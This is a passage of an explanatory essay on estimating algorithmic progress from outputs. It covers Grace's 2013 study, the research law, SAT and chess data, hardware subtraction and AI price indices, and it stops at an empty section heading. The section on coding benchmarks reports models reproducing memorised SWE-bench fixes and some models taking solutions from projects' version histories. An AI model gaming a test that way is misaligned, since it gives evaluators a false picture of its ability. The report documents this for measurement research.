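# Measuring algorithmic progress by its outputs when research effort is hard to observe

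## Why progress is measured by outputs

Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a program achieves with a fixed amount of computing. For example, a new chess program might beat its predecessor on the same machine, or a new training method might produce an equally good language model with half the arithmetic. Forecasters want to know how much an algorithm improves for each year of a capable researcher's time.

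The answer matters a lot for forecasts of AI, because AI systems now do part of the research on AI. If software could do researchers' jobs and their supply multiplied within a few years, whether progress kept accelerating or petered out would depend on how much improvement each further unit of research brought, which economists call the returns to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats these returns as central. It argues that diminishing returns would not prevent progress from continuing to accelerate, but its evidence comes from limited data and simplified models.

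Nobody has a good count of the research that went into better algorithms, but the improvements themselves are much better documented. Most studies therefore measure the improvements (faster solvers, stronger chess programs, models trained with less computing) and reason back to the research behind them.

### Basic terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a class of problems, and a solver is a program that takes any problem of one type and returns an answer. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Hardware progress is growth in the amount of computation a machine delivers per second or per dollar. Someone who replaces a ten-year-old computer and its equally old software benefits from both hardware and algorithmic progress, but sees only their combined effect.

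Research effort is the input to algorithmic progress. It consists of researchers' time and other resources, such as computing for experiments. An output measure is an observable result, such as a solving time, a rating or a score on a fixed set of test problems.

Growth is often expressed as a doubling time or in log points, which are the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Suppose a solver needs 100 seconds for a set of problems in 2010, and its successor needs 25 seconds in 2014 on the same machine. Efficiency has risen fourfold, which is two doublings in four years, so the doubling time is two years. The gain is 1.39 log points, or about 0.35 a year. (A doubling is 0.69 log points, and a tripling is 1.10.) Log points are convenient because gains from different sources can be added together instead of multiplied. If the 2014 machine were also twice as fast, the problems would take an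 eighth of the original time, and the total gain of 2.08 log points would split into 1.39 from the software and 0.69 from the hardware.

Games need a different measure, since a chess program has no solving time. The Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores, with a draw counting as half a win. For a difference of d points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. A rating of 2,800 is meaningful only in relation to the other ratings on the same list.

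### Grace's argument

A short passage by Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the clearest early statement of the reasoning from outputs. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records of improvement in SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and some forms of machine learning. The operations research was mostly mixed integer programming, which looks for the best plan when some quantities, such as shifts or lorries, must be whole numbers.

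MIRI's announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, gave the report's purpose as "intelligence explosion microeconomics", the study of what an AI would gain from work on its own improvement. Grace reasoned that once the most capable minds are software, their intelligence can improve as fast as the underlying algorithms do, so the history of ordinary algorithms is worth studying. She wanted to know how fast algorithms improve, whether they improve steadily or in jumps, and how much of the improvement comes from large insights and how much from later tinkering.

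Grace also wanted to know how the pace of progress depends on the number of people at work and on how freely they share results. She expected research after the arrival of human-level AI to have far more investment and more productive researchers than anything in her records, and warned that past rates of improvement might therefore be a weak guide. To adjust for the difference, a forecaster needs to know how output responds to effort, not only the past rate.

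Yet nearly all the data in her report are about outputs. She wrote that even when a chess project belongs to one person, an outsider cannot tell how much time that person spends on it, or how much of the insight comes from a larger community. She works around this problem in three steps.

1. **Record outputs in place of effort.** Results are easier to observe than the work behind them, so the data consist of what programs achieved and when.
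2. **Assume that effort is roughly stable over a few years.** The size of the group, and the amount of intellectual work done outside it, probably change little over short spans. If progress jumps, one can tentatively look for another cause.
3. **Subtract the hardware.** The rough pace of hardware progress is common knowledge, and one can often assume that people use up-to-date machines. Overall progress minus the approximate contribution of hardware leaves progress in software.

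Grace qualified each of these steps with "probably", "tentatively" or "approximate", and later writers can easily drop those qualifiers when they quote her conclusions. The stable-effort assumption is also weaker than it may seem, because it concerns only changes in effort, not the level. Someone who has no idea whether twenty or two hundred people write Go programs can still be fairly confident that the number did not triple last spring. The assumption is reasonable over two or three years in a settled field. It is poor over a decade, or in a field that has just begun to attract investors, and Grace did not propose it for such cases.

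To subtract hardware's contribution from measured progress, an analyst must know how quickly hardware improved and how much a given speedup raises a chess rating or cuts a solving time. The residual includes the effects of new algorithms and of everything else the analyst did not account for.

Economists have measured productivity the same way for decades, as the growth in a country's output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw the parallel for AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They write that researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly, and so usually estimate it as the rise in capabilities that growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) does not explain. This is the procedure Grace's report used thirteen years earlier, with training compute in place of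 the faster chess computer.

### Why nobody can count the person-years

Person-years are harder to count than they look. Counting them requires finding out who worked on a program and for how long, and the first difficulty is establishing how long each person worked on it.

Grace listed the makers of the better-known Go programs at the time. Individuals or pairs wrote Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi, Aya, Leela and The Many Faces of Go, among others; university groups wrote Fuego, Orego and MoGo. Knowing who wrote a program doesn't show how many hours they spent on it. One author may work ten hours a week alongside a job and another sixty, a sixfold difference in effort between two one-person projects. An author's hours can also change from year to year, such as after finishing a thesis or having a child, and no public record shows the change.

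A program can also contain ideas from people who never worked on it. Houdini was the top-rated chess program when Grace wrote, and its author, Robert Houdart, did all the development himself. A simple count of its research effort would include only his working time and miss what he got from others. In an interview with the chess site ChessBase that Grace quoted at length, Houdart said the open-source program Stockfish inspired the way Houdini spreads its work over several processors. He took many techniques for searching through moves and evaluating positions from IPPOLIT, another open-source program. People around the world sent him positions that Houdini played badly, and some gave him hardware for testing. He said that two decades earlier, an author had to invent every part of such a program from scratch.

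It is hard to say how many person-years Houdini took. Counting only Houdart's work makes him look extraordinarily productive. Adding the work of everybody who contributed to Stockfish and IPPOLIT includes a great deal that had nothing to do with Houdini, and the work on Stockfish is counted twice if Stockfish's effort is also measured separately. Dividing the work between the programs would require judging how much of Houdini's strength came from each borrowed idea, and no record shows this. The effect of this sharing on the pace of the field is also hard to see. Grace looked for a recent general speed-up in chess that she could attribute to open programs, and did not find one in the ratings.

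Borrowing between fields makes it unclear whose research effort to count. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) illustrate this with chess in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for relating research to its results. One could justify counting only the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who does research on game-playing programs. In a young field, this choice has a large effect on the measured growth in research effort, because the narrow group starts with a handful of people and can grow many times faster than the broad one.

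Research effort is hard to observe outside software too. Erdil and colleagues quote the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who set out in 2020 to compare research with results across many industries and had to drop most of the cases they examined. One was the price of artificial light, which has a good, long output series. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall in price, and the economists did not know how to construct a series of research spending that would capture all the relevant work.

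Work by volunteers and work on failed projects mostly goes unrecorded. Someone who runs test games for an open chess program overnight on a home computer is on no payroll, and a programmer who gives up on an engine after two years because it never came near the leaders does not appear on the rating lists. Leaving out failures makes research seem to take less effort than it does. If ten teams put equal effort into ten approaches and only one works, the improvement took ten teams' effort, but a record of successful programs shows only a tenth of it.

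In fields without payroll data, analysts estimate research effort from things they can count. Erdil and colleagues counted tests run on the shared testing platform for Stockfish. For SAT solvers, linear programming and two branches of machine learning, they counted the different people who had published papers on the subject. An author count gives a student with a single workshop paper the same weight as a full-time researcher, and leaves out engineers whose employers do not let them publish. Erdil and colleagues said that their results were sensitive to the measure of effort and that they had too little data to choose a better one on principled grounds.

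Even an exact count of research hours would miss differences in how productive those hours are. Researchers differ in ability, and a growing field's newest hires may be less productive than its existing researchers. Measuring effort by spending does not solve this, because rapid hiring raises wages, so doubling spending buys less than twice as much research. Categories such as "college graduate" also change over long periods, since graduates in 1949 were a much smaller and differently selected group than graduates in 2015.

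The laboratories that train the largest AI models are also secretive, which makes their research effort harder to measure. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) gathered what data they could on staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their staff numbers came from PitchBook, a commercial database that gives a figure for each company about once a year and does not separate researchers and engineers from operations or product staff. They took wages from financial statements for some years at two of the companies, and used job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest.

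Whitfill and Wu defended the staff numbers with an argument that applies to most rough measures of effort. If researchers are a constant share of the staff, total staff grows at the same rate as research staff, so a study of growth rates can use either number. This is correct, and it explains why a rough count is often still useful. But the argument fails if the share changes, and there is little reason to expect it to stay constant when a company grows from a research outfit into a business with hundreds of millions of users and hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff.

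Counting researchers is also no longer enough to measure research effort, because AI research consists largely of experiments in which researchers train trial models to see what works, and a team with ten times the computing power can try more ideas. Laboratories do not publish how much computing power their experiments use. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They called it the coarsest of their variables. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. The sources may well draw the line between training and research in different places. Taken at face value, though, the first figure makes experiments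 a third as large as training and the second makes them nine times as large, a 27-fold difference.

AI assistants are the newest obstacle to measuring research effort. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research work before 2025. They considered this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, but it would not be safe now. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 passage in which OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding assistants for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI gave no starting point, so the share may still be modest. Cunningham and colleagues define research effort as a combination of human researchers, computing for experiments and AI researchers, but they have published estimates for only parts of it and found no data on what laboratories spend on running AI systems for research.

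The last difficulty in the list weakens the stable-effort assumption the most, because it involves an input that can grow a hundredfold between January and July. Unknown hours, borrowed ideas and unrecorded failures also make the level of effort uncertain, but in an ordinary field they need not change much from one year to the next.

### What outputs offer

Results are much better recorded than research effort. Competitions take place on known dates, and they publish and keep their results. The SAT competition of 2007 alone yielded 78,507 results, each the time that one solver took on one problem, and the three competitions that Grace examined yielded 190,074. The organisers used the same type of processor in 2007 and 2009, so when the best solver of 2009 finished an old problem sooner, a faster processor was not the reason.

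Outputs can also be measured years later, because anyone with the old code can run it today on the same computer as the new code. Robert Bixby, who has worked on commercial solvers for mixed integer programming, reported such a test of one solver, CPLEX. The test ran the versions released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 problems from practice, apparently all at one time and on one kind of machine. It therefore measures sixteen years of software progress separately from hardware progress. Chess programs can be compared in the same way. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006, is rated some 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1, which gives it an expected score of about 24% against the newer version. Past effort, such as the number of evenings a programmer worked in 1994, cannot be measured later in this way.

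Some records are less clean. Grace also used historical solving times for SAT problems, collected by the computer scientist João Marques-Silva, but could not establish which hardware had produced them. Records for the largest AI models are even harder to check, because their makers keep the code private and repeating the training would be very expensive. But the flaws in an output record tend to be visible, and a second person can often check them.

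Outputs alone do not measure improvement per unit of effort. Grace found that chess programs had gained around fifty Elo points a year over four decades. That figure would be the same whether fifty people or five thousand had done the work, but a forecaster needs to know how many did to predict the effect of multiplying the number of researchers.

### The research law

The usual way to connect effort with improvement is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Researchers have since applied it to single technologies, including software:

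rate of improvement = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the amount by which efficiency rises per year. The symbols on the right have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning | How to read its value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency | 4 if a program needs a quarter of the computing that it needed at the reference date |
| R | Research effort per year | In person-years, dollars or any other unit, as long as it stays the same |
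| δ | How productive research is in this field | A constant whose size depends on the unit chosen for R |
| λ | Duplication of effort | At 1, twice the effort brings twice the improvement in that year; at 0.5, it brings 1.41 times |
| β | Ideas getting harder to find | At 0, each further percent costs the same effort as the last; at 1, it costs twice as much once A has doubled (if λ is 1) |

Two teams working at the same time may try the same idea, or a tenth person may have to wait for the results of the other nine. This duplication and waiting make λ less than 1. The parameter β reflects how a field uses up its easier improvements over time.

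Papers use different notation. Erdil and colleagues write θ for δ and I for R. Whitfill and Wu use a single exponent φ in place of 1−β. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, keeps the constant δ but measures effort in dollars, starting at $5 billion a year for software research. A value of δ from one paper must therefore be converted before it is used in another paper's equation.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is positive, A^(−β) shrinks as algorithms improve, so effort must rise to keep the growth rate from falling. The growth rate is constant when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This ratio, usually written r, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times algorithmic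 efficiency doubles per doubling of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

The same equation shows why forecasters care whether r is above or below 1. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and computing for experiments does not limit them, each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many of them run, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 (λ is larger than β) and falls if r is below 1.

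Two invented fields show how little of this can be settled from an output record. In both, efficiency doubles every year for four years, so the published curves are identical. The first field has ten researchers throughout and uses 40 person-years. The second starts with ten, doubles its staff smoothly every year, ends with 160 and uses about 216. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 10 person-years in the first field and an average of 54 in the second. With λ at 1, the research law gives a β of 0 for the first field and 1 for the second. If both fields then keep their staff constant, efficiency in the first still doubles every year, while in the second the next doubling takes over 17 months and the one after it almost three years. Grace's inference about jumps would have held in both fields, since effort moved smoothly and a sudden leap would have needed some other explanation. But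 anyone who guessed the wrong staffing would have misjudged the progress made per person-year by a factor of about five.

Comparing how well the law fits with different measures of research effort often fails to identify a usable one. Erdil and colleagues considered this approach. A usable measure should at least fit better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0), but they report that in practice it is common for no available measure to do so. Few people would conclude that research has no effect on progress. It is more likely that the counts are bad, or that effort and efficiency both grow so steadily that statistics cannot separate the effect of effort from the passage of time.

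## Choosing and combining measures of output

The research law requires one number for algorithmic efficiency at each date, but no field produces that number directly. Fields produce thousands of solving times, ratings, error rates or prices. An analyst must choose among them, pick a scale and average the results, and these choices can change the measured rate of progress several-fold.

### Scale

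Grace illustrated the choice of scale with a chess program that becomes faster. Doubling its speed lets it examine twice as many positions per move, but it looks less than twice as far ahead because each extra level of search multiplies the number of positions. She cited an estimate by Levy and Newborn that searching one more level takes about six times the speed. Each doubling of speed also adds a roughly constant number of Elo points, about 60 according to the chess forums she consulted. The table applies both estimates to a hypothetical program that starts by examining a million positions per move.

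| Doublings of speed | Positions per move | Extra levels searched | Elo gain | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 million | 0.8 | 120 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 million | 1.5 | 240 | 80% |
| 6 | 64 million | 2.3 | 360 | 89% |

Suppose the speed doubles every year. Progress accelerates when measured by positions examined per move, which increase by 3 million in the first two years, 12 million in the next two and 48 million in the last two. Progress is steady when measured by search depth or Elo. It slows when measured by expected score, which rises by 17, 13 and then 9 percentage points over the same periods. Plotting Elo against speed instead of time gives a logarithmic curve, because the first 60 points take one million extra positions per move and the last 60 take 32 million. As Grace put it, progress that slows on one measure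 always accelerates on some other.

Percentages cause the same problem in machine learning. Grace quoted Le and colleagues, who claimed in 2012 to have sorted images into 20,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, and called this a 70% relative improvement. That implies a previous best of about 9.3%, so the result is also a gain of 6.5 percentage points, or 7% fewer errors. She also argued that one more percentage point of translation accuracy is worth much more at 90% than at 30%. Going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the remaining mistakes, while going from 30% to 31% removes one in seventy. Translation accuracy can therefore rise more slowly while the software's usefulness grows faster than before.

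The right scale for measuring output depends on the question. For forecasts of self-improving AI, Grace suggested measuring outputs on the same scale as inputs. Once AI systems do the research, gains in computing efficiency directly increase research effort, but gains in Elo points have no such direct effect. To use a steady gain of 60 Elo points a year in the research law, a forecaster must first convert those points into an equivalent amount of computing.

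### Combining many problems into one number

The conditions "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C" make up a small SAT problem, and they all hold if A and C are true and B is false. With three variables, anyone can try all eight combinations, but fifty variables have over a thousand trillion, so solvers need better methods than trying each one. The organisers of the SAT competitions take some problems from industry, make others by hand and generate the rest at random.

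Grace compared the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which used 1,294 industrial and handcrafted problems. She focused on the 189 that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one competitor solved. For each problem she took the fastest time by any solver, so her figures describe the best of the field rather than any single program. The changes over two years varied widely. The ratios of new time to old time were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, about 6% of the times changed by less than 1%, and a few problems took two to ten times longer.

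Adding up the times would be the simplest way to summarise these results, but the total depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. Suppose three problems take 1, 100 and 10,000 seconds. If a new solver halves the time on the two easier ones, the total falls by only 0.5%. If it halves the hardest one alone, the total falls by almost 50%. The times in the competitions covered about six orders of magnitude, which Grace took as a sign that the organisers cared about problems of every difficulty. She therefore gave each problem equal weight by dividing its later time T₁ by its earlier time T₀ and averaging the ratios:

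mean ratio = (1/n) · Σ (T₁/T₀)

Since the competitions are two years apart, the yearly reduction in time is one minus the square root of the mean ratio. A ratio of 0.65 means 35% less time after two years, or 19% less per year. The table also groups the problems by how long they took at first, with the number of problems in brackets.

| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio, all problems | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
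| Yearly reduction, all problems | 13% (138) | 36% (51) | 19% (189) |
| Under 1 second at first | 8% (18) | 21% (2) | 9% (20) |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 12% (47) | 21% (12) | 14% (59) |
| Over 100 seconds | 16% (73) | 43% (37) | 24% (110) |

The combined figure of 19% averages over problems, and almost three quarters of the problems come from the slower first period. Giving the two periods equal weight, by multiplying 0.75 by 0.41 and spreading the result over four years, yields about 26% a year. Both figures are higher than the range in Grace's summary, which is 5–15% a year depending on the type of problem. Readers who learn of her results second-hand are likely to see the lower range, because AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) reprints the summary without the tables.

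Progress was faster on harder problems in both periods, and the second period had a larger share of them. This shift in the mix explains little of the acceleration, since progress sped up in every group. With the 2007–2009 mix of problems, the yearly reduction in 2009–2011 would still have been about 32%. If progress really is faster on harder problems, it should slow on any one problem as that problem becomes easier.

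Luck also affects these averages. Two equally hard problems might happen to take 10 and 20 seconds in the first year, then 20 and 10 seconds two years later. Nothing has improved, but the ratios of later to earlier times are 2 and 0.5, and their mean of 1.25 looks like a 25% slowdown. A geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, would give exactly 1. Grace recognised that her method gives too much weight to problems that solvers happened to finish quickly in the first year, and so understates progress. Luck may also exaggerate the advantage of the harder problems, since a problem that happens to be slow in the first year is put in the "hard" group and then tends to speed up.

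Time-outs are another weakness. The competitions stop a solver at a time limit, so the record gives only a lower bound on the time an unsolved problem needs. Grace treated such times as infinite and left them out of the averages, to keep changes in the set of solvable problems from distorting the results directly. The averages therefore miss every problem that went from unsolved to solved, and these may be the largest improvements. In the historical times that Marques-Silva collected, one problem was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994 and took 0.21 seconds in 1996, a gain of at least 14,000-fold.

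The randomly generated problems needed a different method, because the organisers made new ones each time from the same distributions. Median times are hard to compare because roughly half of the problems in each distribution have a solution and the rest don't, and the two halves take very different amounts of time. The median therefore changes sharply depending on which half it falls in. Grace used the 25th and 75th percentiles instead. Over both periods, the time fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile and by 29% at the 75th, so using the 75th rather than the 25th more than doubles the rate.

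### Which problems get into the record

Speedups vary so much between problems that anyone who picks problems after seeing the results can find almost any rate of progress. The most improved tenth of the 189 SAT problems took very roughly 95% less time after two years, compared with 35% less for the whole set. Even an honest expert who wants to show how far a field has come will naturally choose a striking example, which can give readers an inflated impression of progress.

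Grace found several such examples. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that became about twice as fast to solve every year from 1988 to 2003, or about 44,000 times faster overall. With solving times falling 19% a year, the SAT solvers would have become about 25 times faster over the same fifteen years. Some of this gap may be a real difference between the two kinds of problem, but Grace thought it very likely that Grötschel chose his example for its large speedup. Marques-Silva's times allow a comparison within SAT, and he also chose problems that illustrate fast progress. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, on unknown hardware.

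Funding appeals have a similar bias. A 2004 report by Keyes and colleagues, *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, described magnetic fusion simulations in which software had contributed about as much as hardware. For simulations of magnetic materials called spin systems, it attributed a thousandfold gain between 1970 and 1995 to faster computers and a further ten-million-fold gain to better algorithms. Grace noted that the report was apparently written to win support for such simulations, so its examples probably favour fast progress.

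Testing many problems at once reduces the bias but may not remove it. Bixby's test of CPLEX started from a library of 2,791 problems, from which the testers removed duplicates, many problems they considered too easy, and a few they considered too hard. The field of mixed integer programming also attracted attention partly because its solvers had improved so much. An optimistic sample is still useful because it indicates the upper end of what algorithms have achieved.

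Grace trusted competitions more than retrospective examples because the organisers choose the problems before they know how well the new solvers will do. Competitors can still tune their programs to published problems that return in later years. She thought this effect was small because performance improved more on the random problems, which are always new, than on the others. Her tables support this at the 75th percentile (29% a year against 19%) but not at the 25th (12%).

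A later experiment gives better evidence on both points. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) took the competition winners from 2002 to 2022 and two older solvers, and ran nearly all of their code on the same computers from 2016. It counted how many problems from six competitions each solver finished within 5,000 seconds, a measure that includes the newly solvable problems missing from Grace's averages. Some researchers had suspected that recent competitions select problems that suit recent solvers. If so, the newer solvers should have lost much of their lead on the 2011 problems, but they kept it.

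Biere and colleagues acknowledged that they all had a stake in the competition as entrants or organisers, and that developers tune new solvers on problems from earlier years. The 2022 winner beat the 2021 winner on the 2021 problems, which the 2022 winner's developers could study. On the 2002 problems, which developers were less likely to have used for tuning, the 2019 winner came first. Recent solvers were far ahead of early ones on every set, so tuning may explain small differences between neighbouring years but hardly two decades of progress. The kind of task affects measured progress more than tuning does. Biere and colleagues cite a study that tested recent winners on a related type of problem, MaxSAT, and found that they improved on the much older solver MiniSat in only two families of problems.

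Even a fair sample of problems covers only the qualities that somebody has decided to measure. For example, it is easier to test speech recognition on a fixed set of recordings than to find out how many everyday situations it works well in. Developers put more work into improving a score when it is published, so Grace expected her data to overstate the progress that people care about. But programmers also sacrifice some speed to make their algorithms more general and easier to maintain and use, and a record of solving times does not include these improvements.

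### When a test stops measuring ability

Two widely used tests of AI programming ability show how an output measure can fail even though its scores keep rising. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an earlier one and discard those that were flawed. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. This could have meant that models were improving more slowly or that something was wrong with the remaining problems.

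OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly hidden tests that check for details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails.

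About 82 problems are flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model at 80.9% could then gain only about 3 more points, and scores would level off however fast ability grew. Because the auditors looked only at problems that o3 often failed, their 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the full benchmark, and their method would have missed tests that are too easy to pass.

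Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all three reproduced some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required. An analyst who did not account for contamination would count memorised answers as algorithmic progress.

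OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

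A score of 80.3% means that the leading model passed about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The model may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories. The jump of 57 points surely includes real progress, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

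### Price per token and price per task

Accuracy scores also leave out what an answer costs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out that much of the recent gain on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models. They instead measured the price of reaching a given score and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, though the rate depends on the score chosen. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and sellers' profit margins, so they measure algorithmic progress only indirectly.

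Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared two ways of tracking the price per token between January 2025 and July 2026. A matched-model index follows the price of each model over its life, and it fell by just 0.07 log points a year, or 7%. This index misses the main way in which buyers benefit, which is that sellers release better models at about the old price. Zhu therefore also estimated the price at constant capability with a regression:

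log price = α + β · capability + month effect

Here β is the extra price that buyers pay for more capability, and the month effects measure how prices change when capability is held constant. The capability-adjusted price fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89 log points. Average posted prices rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models.

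The estimated yearly fall in the price index depends on the scale used to measure capability. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one scale, which agrees closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar combined measure. Ten of the benchmarks link older models to newer ones, and six of those ten showed signs consistent with contamination. Leaving out the six barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it lowered the estimated yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.34, or from 0.89 to 0.38 without correction for errors in the capability scores. The estimate fell because the price index is calculated from the distances between models, which changed even though their order barely did. A benchmark that ranks models reliably may therefore still be unsuitable for measuring the rate of progress.

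Buyers care more about the cost of a finished task than the cost of a token. The two can diverge because reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a task may take many more tokens than before. Zhu first concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but withdrew this claim in the revised paper, which gives three estimates made with somewhat different methods: a rise of 0.31 log points a year from April 2025, a rise of 0.79 from September 2025 and a fall of 0.48 from March 2026. The quality-adjusted price rose faster than the matched-model index per task in the two longer periods and fell faster in the shortest.

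All of these estimates have 95% intervals that include zero, so it is unclear from the data whether the price per task rose or fell. The main reason is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The per-token figure also depended on the dates used. The first version ran to August 2026 and gave a fall of 0.73 a year, but the prices for that last month came from a different source, and models present in both months had a median price change of zero.

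Analysts find much faster declines in cost when they track the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that this cost falls 13-fold a year, or 2.56 log points. Its estimate uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and number of tokens at each date, while Zhu's index averages over the models on sale. Zhu could not check the faster rate because the per-task data covered only 14 of the 87 models used to estimate it.

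The cost per task can rise while staying flat relative to the cost of human labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, observes that the cost per task has risen sharply as models take on longer tasks. It also compared that cost with what a human would charge for the same work, using the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. Current leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on these tasks, and this share has not increased as models improved.

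## Subtracting the contribution of hardware

Whichever output measure an analyst chooses, part of its rise comes from faster machines. Grace's third step removes that part with a short calculation:

software progress per year = total progress per year − (exchange rate × hardware doublings per year)

The exchange rate is how much the output measure rises when computing doubles and the software stays the same. Suppose a game program gains 50 Elo points a year, each doubling of computing adds 30 points, and computing doubles every two years. Hardware then contributes 15 points a year and software the other 35.

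The calculation requires a hardware trend, an exchange rate that holds for the programs in question, and knowledge of the machines people actually used. The exchange rate has to come from experiments.

If a machine twice as fast halves every solving time, the analyst can remove the contribution of hardware by dividing the total speedup by the hardware speedup. For example, if a problem is solved 1,000 times as fast on a machine that is 20 times as fast, software accounts for a factor of 50. In natural logarithms, the same calculation is a subtraction, 6.9 − 3.0 = 3.9.

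### A worked example from chess

In Grace's records, chess programs gain about 50 Elo points a year. In 1991, Levy and Newborn estimated that each extra level of search adds about 200 points and requires six times the speed. That is 2.58 doublings, so each doubling adds about 77 points. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, hardware contributes about 52 points a year. This is slightly more than the whole gain, so four decades of work on chess software would have contributed nothing.

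The chess forums that Grace consulted gave lower estimates of 60 points for doubling a processor's speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. The table shows how much progress is left to attribute to software under each of these estimates. Grace published no such table; the entries are illustrative calculations from her figures.

| Elo points per doubling | Left for software if computing doubles every 18 months | Left for software if it doubles every 24 months |
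|---|---|---|
| 77 | −2 a year | 11 a year |
| 60 | 10 a year | 20 a year |
| 40 | 23 a year | 30 a year |

Plausible inputs put software's share of the progress anywhere from zero to 60%. The estimate is this sensitive because software's contribution is a residual, which can be a small difference between two larger numbers. With 60 points per doubling and an 18-month doubling time, raising the exchange rate by 10% adds 4 points to hardware's yearly contribution and cuts software's by 40%. Grace called the estimates very noisy, but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress. An even split would require an exchange rate of about 38 points with an 18-month doubling time, or 50 points with a two-year one.

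The highest exchange rate is also the least convincing. It comes from 1970s experiments in which Thompson played versions of the program BELLE against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level added around 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, but less above that. The best programs reached 2,000 around 1980, so the figure is probably too high for most of the period since then. Levy and Newborn also argued from history that the best programs gained 200 points for each level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Their estimate can't be used to measure hardware's share of the gain because, as Grace pointed out, it requires roughly zero software progress over those eleven years.

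Other evidence suggests that faster hardware adds much less. Grace used a 2008 change of machines on a Swedish rating list to estimate that doubling processor speed adds only 0 to 30 points, after allowing for extra processor cores and a new operating system. If each doubling adds 30 points and speed doubles every 18 months, software would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year.

### Running old and new programs on the same machine

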